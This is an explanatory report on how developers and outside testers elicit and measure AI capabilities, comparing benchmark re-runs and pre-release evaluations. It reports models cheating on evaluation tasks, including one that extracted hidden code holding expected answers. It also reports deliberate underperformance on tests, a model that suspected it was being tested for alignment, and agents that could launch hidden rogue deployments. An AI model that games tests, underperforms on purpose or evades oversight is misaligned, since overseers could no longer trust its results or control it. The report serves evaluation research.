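- Expert-written answers for a dangerous biology test are themselves sensitive, so the reviewer has to store and handle them securely.
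- The work takes time, and 80 person-hours were not enough to train five models on every task.

Reinforcement learning does not require correct answers if the reviewer can score the model's attempts, as in capture-the-flag tasks. It may also suit models trained to reason at length, since examples written by another model could disrupt how they work. But it cannot reinforce a skilled approach that the model never tries, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could deliberately avoid trying it.

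### Applying the results to another model

Both teams that worked with locked models share Redwood Research's doubt that planted weaknesses behave like natural ones. Taylor and colleagues think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of goals it acquired in training, since such a model might resist elicitation. But a model that has to reason its way to underperforming could be easier to detect, because its transcripts may contain traces of reasoning that the planted models had no need to do.

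A third case is a model that lacks only a good prompt or tool. Nobody has trained it to hide anything, and one example may help it little if it needs a web browser. So when fine-tuning recovers a planted ability, the reviewer learns that the method works on at least one kind of weakness. Failure is more worrying, because the reviewer has then missed an ability that the model certainly had.

The contest also had only one reviewing team, and both underperforming models came from the same Llama model. All the tests had clear right answers. Nobody yet knows how well the methods would work on open-ended tasks such as planning research, where deliberate underperformance is harder to tell from an honest attempt.

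Gains from scaffolds and budgets may not carry over any better. UK AISI found early on that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area did not show how much the model could help in others. Even on a fixed set of tasks, average scores hide declines on individual tasks. UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

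A reviewer therefore cannot take the 59% from the cyber ranges and add it to a developer's score on another test. If the developer capped its runs at 2 million tokens, it is more useful to rerun ten of its failed tasks, preferably the longest, with 50 million. If several succeed, the reviewer has direct evidence that the reported score is too low. If none do, the reviewer should read the late parts of the transcripts before using more tokens, because the next step depends on whether the model was still making progress at 50 million tokens or had been repeating the same command since the first million.

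## Public re-runs of scores that developers have published

Developers usually keep the tasks in their dangerous capability evaluations secret, but they advertise their scores on public benchmarks, and outsiders often run the same benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, puzzles or programming, not dangerous skills. They are useful here because developers and outsiders both publish their scores and, often, enough of their settings for readers to work out why the scores differ.

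### FrontierMath and o3

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every model available at the time scored below 2%. He said o3 scored over 25% in internal testing with "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%.

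TechCrunch quoted Epoch AI's possible reasons why OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 was higher than the independent one. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since one release of FrontierMath had 180 problems and a later one had 290. OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

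OpenAI's score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, and Epoch AI's 10% on 290 means 29. If the larger release kept all 180 of the earlier problems, Epoch AI's run solved at most 29 of them, or 16%. That is still too far below 25% to be chance, so the different problem sets can't explain the whole gap, and the model or the way OpenAI ran it must have differed too.

Computing power probably explains much of the difference between the scores. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's figure, but most people remembered the higher one. Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm this explanation or measure how much each cause contributed, because the public model was not the one behind the December figure and Epoch AI could not see OpenAI's scaffold. Epoch AI's score for a smaller model, o3-mini, also differed from OpenAI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath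 results* quotes Epoch AI as writing, "We lack full insight into their methods".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set private so that it could still test independently. The private set makes it possible to compare a developer's scores on problems it has and hasn't seen, which is a better test for leaked answers than a promise not to train on them.

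Newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3 when TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* covered the dispute. It is a mistake for reviewers to change the model version, the settings and the tasks all at once. The earlier formula for splitting a gap into its causes assumes that both sides ran the same tasks, so it has no term for them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and two settings

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. Its score depends on how its moves compare with those of human players. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

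OpenAI thought these scores were too low and looked at transcripts to find out why. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes them to two features of ARC Prize's scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost the record of its own moves. OpenAI re-ran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined gain, so readers cannot tell how much came from each change.

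Here the developer accused an outside tester of under-elicitation. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and it had measured the gain itself on games that anyone can download. ARC Prize produced stronger evidence in September, when it ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on private games with both kinds of scaffold. Its Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

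| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so nobody can estimate run-to-run variance from these figures. The dip at low effort on the Standard scaffold might be chance. The gap between the scaffolds is too large to be chance, since the lowest Provider Adapter score is 34 points above the highest Standard one. Because the model, games and tester were the same for both scaffolds, this is about as direct a confirmation of OpenAI's explanation as possible, though for a newer model than the one in OpenAI's complaint.

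Astra scored almost 100% with the Provider Adapter, which handles its memory differently, but a reviewer with only the Standard scaffold could easily have concluded that it was levelling off somewhere above 60%. On that scaffold, raising the effort from medium to high added 16 points, but the next two steps added only 4.5 and 3.4. The Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both set-ups solved.

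ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All twelve of these runs cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000, so a reviewer who kept to the cap would have had to stop each one early.

The right score depends on the claim. The Standard scores, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are the right ones for comparing the two models. Many reports instead compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%, which mixes the two scaffolds. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this. The Provider Adapter score is a better measure of what Astra can do, because any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's public interface. If these games had been a dangerous capability test with a threshold of 80%, an inability claim based on Astra's Standard score would have been false.

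A scaffold can also supply the skill being tested. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that its hand-built scaffold was written for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For this reason, ARC Prize originally allowed no custom scaffolds on its official leaderboard. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, and its gain appeared on private games. A hand-built scaffold can still be fair in a dangerous capability test, because an attacker who knows which system they want to break into can write software for that one target.

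### Terminal-Bench and the size of one task

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's model, scored 57.9% on version 4.0 of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently, got 59.6%, according to Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche*. The two scores differ by 1.7 percentage points, and one task is worth about 1.5 points because the benchmark has 66 tasks.

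The two results differ by 1.7 points, or about one task. If Astra solves a third of the tasks about half the time and gets the same result on the others in every run, the standard deviation of a single run is about 3.6 points, so chance could explain the gap without any difference in elicitation. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a larger difference when it changed the scaffold. It reported 59% for Astra in its general index and 56% when it ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

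The gap between the published score and the re-run is harder to dismiss for Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. Anthropic reported 66.4%, while Artificial Analysis got 59.6%, the same as it got for Astra. Opus 5.5 therefore leads Astra by 8.5 points in Anthropic's comparison but ties with it in the independent one. A single run of 66 pass-or-fail tasks cannot produce these percentages (39 solved would be 59.1%, and 40 would be 60.6%), which suggests that both testers averaged several runs. If each made three runs, the 6.8-point gap would be more than twice its standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Something in the set-up probably differed, but nobody has published a test that would identify it. According to Terminal-Bench, most of the errors that remain in version 4.0 are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit, so a reviewer might start by counting those.

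The rows below cover other versions of the benchmark. In each row, the model's developer again got a higher score than another tester did.

| Model | Terminal-Bench version | Developer's figure | Another tester's figure | Gap in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 82.7% | 73.2% (Vals AI) | about 8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% (OpenAI) | about 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 82.7% | 78.9% (OpenAI) | about 3 |
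| Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 | 84.3% | 83.4% (OpenAI) | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0 | 66.4% | 59.6% (Artificial Analysis) | about 4 |

The figures for version 2.1 come from R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). For version 2.0, the developer's figure comes from Buntz's *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (2026), and the independent one comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). Vals AI ran every model on the same scaffold, Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than a point below its published 69.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored more than nine points below its published score, so GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from about 13 points to about 5.

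The shared scaffold may lack something that GPT-5.5 needs, such as compaction, but nobody seems to have checked. Time limits are another possible explanation. Anthropic reported 82% for Mythos Preview on version 2.0 and 92.1% on version 2.1. Buntz takes this as a sign of how sensitive the benchmark is to scaffold and timeout choices.

The gaps could also arise if a developer tries several configurations and publishes the best score. TNW reports that Stanford researchers call re-running a benchmark under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing". Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from skilled elicitation unless the developer discloses how many configurations it tried.

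### When both sides agree on the wrong score

A faulty task can reject a correct solution no matter which team runs it, so two careful teams could get closely matching scores and both be wrong about the model. This could happen with SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re measured how defective tasks affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They repaired defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, released the result as version 2.1 and compared the scores of 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points. On the repaired tasks, 28.8% of the tokens that version 2.0 counted as spent on failures had gone into work that version 2.1 accepts as solvable.

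Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or processing power for even the reference solution to finish consistently. In another task, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query while the tests expected Spark SQL, a different dialect. An agent that followed the instructions would fail even with a better scaffold.

The order of the agents hardly changed after the repairs, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. Defects that lower every agent's score have little effect on a comparison between agents, but they matter much more for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because that claim depends on the level of the score. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a dangerous capability test reject every correct solution, and the threshold is 50%. A model that solves 64% of the sound tasks will score about 45% overall. The developer reports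 45%, a re-run with the same settings confirms it, and a stronger scaffold may bring only a small gain, because no model can pass the broken tasks. All three results suggest that the model is below the threshold, even though it scores above 50% on the sound tasks.

Terminal-Bench now has a rule for what testers must repeat after a repair. A change to the tasks, instructions or resources requires new runs, a change to the scorer alone requires only rescoring the old outputs, and a change to the documentation requires neither. Version 4.1, for example, keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0 and scores them with updated checks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Testers can rescore old outputs because the software saves each agent's output and scores it in a separate environment, a design that Terminal-Bench introduced partly to prevent reward hacking. A developer that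 stored its outputs this way could correct a scoring error in its safety tests in hours, even after retiring the model.

### Cyber benchmarks

Few public re-runs concern cyber skills. The best known is still Project Naptime's, whose scaffold overturned GPT-4 Turbo's low score on CyberSecEval 2.

More recently, OpenAI changed a cyber score it had published. When it launched Astra, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, as 5.5%. It later changed the figure to 11.5%, one of five metrics that *Fortune* found OpenAI had altered after publication. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol, and the company told *Fortune* that it was looking into reverting the change, as TNW reports. Ordinary customers cannot use that level, so 5.5% may be the fairer estimate of what they could achieve. But someone who stole the model's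 weights could choose any setting, so a claim about that risk would need the higher figure.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. That noise may explain some of the other edits, but a score that doubles when the reasoning level changes reflects the change in settings. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. In the meantime, reviewers comparing results should save a dated copy of the developer's page.

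### Lessons for confidential tests

Public re-runs are a poor guide to developers' motives on dangerous capability tests, where a developer may be content with a low score. On a public benchmark, a developer wants the highest score it can honestly claim, and the table of Terminal-Bench results suggests that it usually gets higher scores from its own model than outsiders do. An outsider's failure to beat a developer on Terminal-Bench is therefore weak evidence that they would fail to beat it on a confidential biology test.

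Reviewers can check whether the developer ran its safety tests with the same scaffold, reasoning effort and budget that it used for the scores in its launch announcement. If the advertised score relied on compaction and the safety test did not, that difference is a good place to begin independent re-elicitation. Reviewers can rerun a few of the failed safety tasks with the advertised set-up to see, at little cost, whether the difference affected the results.

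Public reporting of evaluation settings is poor. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. Astra's Standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort alone, so a re-run that had to guess this setting would show very little. Missing settings should be easier to deal with in private, because a willing developer can give a reviewer its configuration files under a confidentiality agreement without publishing them.

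Confidential suites are less exposed to leaked answers, one of the main weaknesses of public tests, and OpenAI recommends private or newly built tasks for this reason. But secrecy also makes broken tasks harder to find. Terminal-Bench repaired 19 tasks for version 4.0, partly because users had reported problems, and a secret biology or cyber suite has no public users to report them. A reviewer can partly compensate by running every task's reference solution under the same limits as the model, which would have exposed the eight under-resourced tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

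Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks from version 4.0, two because models refused to do them and two because every recent model solved them every time. Both decisions make sense for ranking models, but reviewers should keep such tasks in a dangerous capability test. A task that models refuse may be exactly the kind that matters, and the tester should run it with a helpful-only model. Removing a task that every model solves lowers the score and could bring a model back under its threshold.

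## Outside testers' results on models before release

On a public benchmark, readers can compare a developer's score with an outsider's because both ran the same tasks. Outsiders who test a model before its release usually use their own tasks, so their results can contradict the developer's conclusion about risk without showing whether the developer's score was right. As far as the published accounts show, none of the best-documented tests, from METR's work on OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 to its assessment inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, re-ran the developer's evaluation with the same settings.

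METR's *Featured Research* lists twelve capability evaluations it carried out with a developer's cooperation, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Three more, of DeepSeek and Qwen models, had no company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access and tokens.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation. Staff first use a small set of practice tasks to learn how the model behaves, choose a scaffold and correct spurious failures. Then they run the model six times on each of more than a hundred other tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but the software often breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any success came from cheating.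 The process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Four days of work on o1-preview

METR's test of o1-preview, published on 12 September 2024, is a clear case of elicitation changing an outside tester's own result. o1-preview was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. At first, METR's agent did far worse with o1-preview than with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After four days of work on the scaffold, o1-preview performed as well as the best model then available to the public.

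If METR had lost access on the first day, it might have reported that OpenAI's newest model was less capable than earlier ones. The most likely reason for the poor start is that METR had built its scaffold around earlier models, which behaved differently. Nobody knows how much another four days of work would have raised the score. METR's latest round of work had just produced a large gain, so it had little reason to think the gains were over, and even the improved score was a weak upper bound on the model's capabilities.

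The case is also relevant to testing in stages. UK AISI starts with light automated tests and moves on to manual elicitation if the results are concerning or surprising. A new kind of model in an old scaffold may score too low to cause concern, and so never get the manual elicitation that would raise its score. UK AISI considers it an open question how well light tests stand in for deeper ones, and where they would wrongly suggest that a model lacks a capability.

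### The joint tests of late 2024

Two government institutes, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), had similar trouble with o1, the full model that followed o1-preview three months later. US AISI is part of NIST and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes tested o1 before its release in December 2024. They had already tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October. Each institute ran its own tests, and they shared their first findings with the developer before release.

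US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a procedure much like METR's in their report on Sonnet, in which staff corrected faults on practice tasks before the full run. That procedure was not enough for o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain in their report on o1 that the early version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the full run, so they returned to the practice tasks and ran everything again. They warn that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

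The two institutes used the same basic agent design but different cyber tasks, and got different results for o1. In every row below except the second, a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

| Test | o1 | Best older model tested |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public challenges from Cybench | 45% | 35% |
| US AISI: the same challenges, average of single attempts | 34.5% | 29.8% |
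| UK AISI: tasks at "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI: 13 tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% or 46% | 46% |

In US AISI's tests, o1 outperformed every older model. In UK AISI's tests, it matched the upgraded Sonnet or scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error. A developer with only one of these suites could have reached either conclusion in good faith, depending on which suite it had.

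The o1 report gives the apprentice-level score as 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results. Each of the 13 tasks is worth almost 8 points, so the discrepancy is about one task. But it determines whether o1 looks equal to Sonnet or weaker, so the outside tester's figures need checking as well as the developer's.

US AISI also published success rates for each task, which help separate solid gains from lucky ones. o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the older models solved, one of them in all ten attempts. If an older model were equally good at that challenge, and the two models had ten successes in twenty attempts between them, the chance that all ten were o1's would be 1 in 184,756. By the same calculation, o1's three successes on the second challenge would happen by luck about 10% of the time, and its single success on the third would happen half the time. The reported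 lead of ten points, or four tasks, therefore rests partly on a few rare successes. These tasks still count towards what o1 can do, because a hacker may need only one success, but they are weak evidence that it is better than Sonnet.

There are also signs that 45% was too low. US AISI stopped each attempt after 100 messages, by which point the older models had mostly levelled off but o1 was still solving more challenges. Both institutes spent far less on each task than a person would have cost. UK AISI wrote that it did not have time to assess the ceiling of o1's abilities. It had tried only one type of agent and had not adapted it to individual tasks, although other existing designs might have drawn out more.

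Tools made a bigger difference to a biology result. US AISI gave Sonnet questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts in every category except reading data tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A developer that used expert performance as its threshold and tested without tools would have concluded that the model was safely below that threshold on sequence questions. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

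US AISI and UK AISI deliberately tuned their agents to work particularly well with the old and new versions of Sonnet. They wanted a cautious estimate of whether the upgraded Sonnet was more capable than its rivals at tasks that could cause harm. This suits a safety test but makes the comparison between companies less fair, as the institutes acknowledge.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the company tested the model for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and that the institutes tested it too. The institutes compared Sonnet and o1 with older models. Their figures can show that a new model is more capable than those already available to the public, but they don't measure how well Anthropic or OpenAI had elicited its capabilities.

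### The unexplained gap between Anthropic and METR

A more direct comparison came a few months later, when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for the new model and 0.21 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that the two institutes had tested. METR had earlier got a score of 0.51 with that older model on the same part of RE-Bench.

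Anthropic wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's but did not explain why. A critic who compares companies' safety claims with their published results took this to mean that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allowed that there might be a good reason for the difference. The critic's main evidence is that the two teams' scores for one model differed by 0.30, ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between its two models.

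Weaker elicitation could plausibly explain the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results, but this is an inference. The teams may have allowed different amounts of time or computing power, scaled the raw results differently, or counted attempts differently. According to the same critic, Anthropic gave its models one attempt on tasks of this kind. Google DeepMind once did the same on its own AI research test, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. A change in counting can therefore produce a larger gap than the one between Anthropic and METR.

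Anthropic could find out which explanation is right by running METR's scaffold on its own machines and scoring the results by its own rules. If the score stayed near 0.21, the difference would come from the scoring or the limits. If the score rose towards 0.51, the difference would come from Anthropic's weaker scaffold.

In the meantime, any claim that a model can't do something should take account of the higher figure. If Anthropic's threshold had been 0.4, the older model would have been well below it on Anthropic's own score and above it on METR's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, was probably at least as capable, so 0.24 would have been a poor basis for saying that it could not do the work. The only good reason to ignore METR's figure would be that METR's rules gave the model more help than anyone would have in practice.

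### Successes that the checks removed

In these cases, a second team or a better set-up raised the score. METR has increasingly had to correct its own results downward. In June 2025 it reported clearer and clearer examples of models cheating on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. METR now routinely checks for cheating. Software and language models flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review each flagged run before anyone changes its score.

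Such a review reduced GPT-5.4's estimate from about 13 hours to about 6, and METR and OpenAI appear to agree on the reduction. OpenAI presents it to other testers as an example of good reporting, and wants them to state which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced no usable figure because the result depended so heavily on that judgement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version that presumably ran without some of the usual safeguards, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to running it in Codex. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected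 answer.

METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
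| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the first figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

The figures are so far apart because of how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve to the results in which the log-odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

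log-odds of success = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, in hours. The curve crosses 50% when the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) hours. Suppose a model solves 88% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks. Then *a* is 2, *b* is two thirds, and the horizon is 8 hours. If a more generous scorer accepts enough doubtful runs to raise the second figure to 73%, *b* falls to one third and the horizon jumps to 64 hours. A change of 23 points on the longest tasks has multiplied the horizon by eight, and the new figure lies far beyond any task in the test.

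Each way of handling cheating assumes something about what would have happened without the loophole. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which is sometimes false, so it tends to make the figure too low. Counting it as success assumes that the model could always have done the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the tasks the model cheated on were no harder for it than the rest, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Closing the loopholes and running those tasks again would be better than any of the three. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help.

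METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgment of what the model could not do depended partly on the developer's own results. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

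Undetected cheating makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so removing it from the results usually helps the developer's case. A developer whose model is near a threshold would gain from labelling doubtful successes as cheating, which is a reason to want outsiders to make the correction. METR published alternative results, which let readers see how much the label matters.

Outside testers also check whether models underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, led GPT-5.5 to believe that a high score might block its release or trigger "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a model. According to OpenAI, the model still answered every question correctly in both versions of one test and 99.6% in another. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with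 none of the control samples. So the model did not hide its ability when it had a reason to, but this might partly be because it suspected a test. Apollo needed access to the reasoning to detect that suspicion, since the scores alone would not have revealed it.

### When models outgrow the tasks

In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR could describe the model as a low-risk improvement on its predecessor with some confidence, because many of METR's tasks were longer than the model could handle. The top of the range was under five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method and almost 900 times when METR left out the cheating.

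In May 2026, METR reached the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart. It attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model fails few of the tasks in a suite, testers can't find the limit of its ability, however good the elicitation is. The score is also for an early version of the model, which may differ from the one Anthropic's customers received.

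UK AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, left more room for a higher score, because Mythos Preview completed only 22 of its 32 steps on average. But that result can only show a limit for the budget and scaffold that UK AISI used. When a score is still rising with the budget, OpenAI advises testers to report it as the result for the budget and scaffold they used, not as the most the model can do.

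In November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

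These tasks let METR measure failure again, but they make under-elicitation harder to detect. When a model fails to find a flag, a reader of the transcript can often see that it ran out of tokens or misused a tool. When it designs a dull evaluation, the cause could be poor judgement, a prompt that did not explain what METR finds useful, or a marker's particular tastes. To check the result, a second team would need to use METR's markers or show that its own mark the same way.

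### Tests on models that companies had not released

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used them. The report moved away from testing single models at the point of release.

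According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the capability measurements came from six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did best where progress is easy to verify. On MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They completed tasks there that would take a person weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR again found cheating among the apparently successful runs on its longest tasks.

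METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined company effort to shut it down. The claim about what agents could not do rests partly on their poor performance in stealth and strategy, so it is open to the same question METR puts to developers, whether someone with more time or a better scaffold would have got more out of the models. METR had a month to test four companies' models. Its conclusion does not depend on elicitation alone, because it also considered other evidence, such as how companies use and monitor their agents and the absence of known cases.

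METR prepared a private report for each company and avoided inviting comparisons between companies in its public report. Only METR and the company could therefore have seen any gap between METR's scores and the company's own.

METR had much longer inside Anthropic later that year, from 12 August to 29 October, to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time it used Anthropic's own benchmark index, and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

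The gap is small enough that METR's interval includes Anthropic's figure. The explanation still matters, because a system card that covers only released models will lag behind the models the company is using. METR pointed out that the index, which consists of easily verified tasks, may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

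### The closest cases to a re-run

A few of these cases partly resembled a same-settings re-run. Two involved Anthropic. In another, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 with malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a general way past the model's safeguards that worked across those requests. This was an independent test using the developer's own material, but it tested the safeguards and not the model's underlying skill.

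US AISI ran o1 on Cybench, a publicly available benchmark, but moved it to a different agent framework and fixed bugs in some of the challenges. Another team using the public version would have run a slightly different test.

The institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore came closer to a real replication in October and November 2024. All three ran Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on the same public benchmarks of mathematics, reading and performance in fourteen languages. Their experts met weekly to coordinate. According to NIST, the institutes knew some of the questions were too easy for current models but accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a benchmark jointly. They were not checking a developer's claim, and none of the benchmarks measured a dangerous capability.

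| Case | What the two sides shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, RE-Bench | The model and METR's tasks | The team running the test, and possibly the limits, the scoring and the number of attempts |
| US AISI on o1 | Public Cybench challenges | The agent, and repairs to some of the tasks |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's list of malicious requests | The methods, which UK AISI chose in order to defeat the safeguards |
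| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic's benchmark index | The set of models included |
| Three institutes on Llama 3.1 405B | The model and the benchmarks | The testers, none of whom was the developer |

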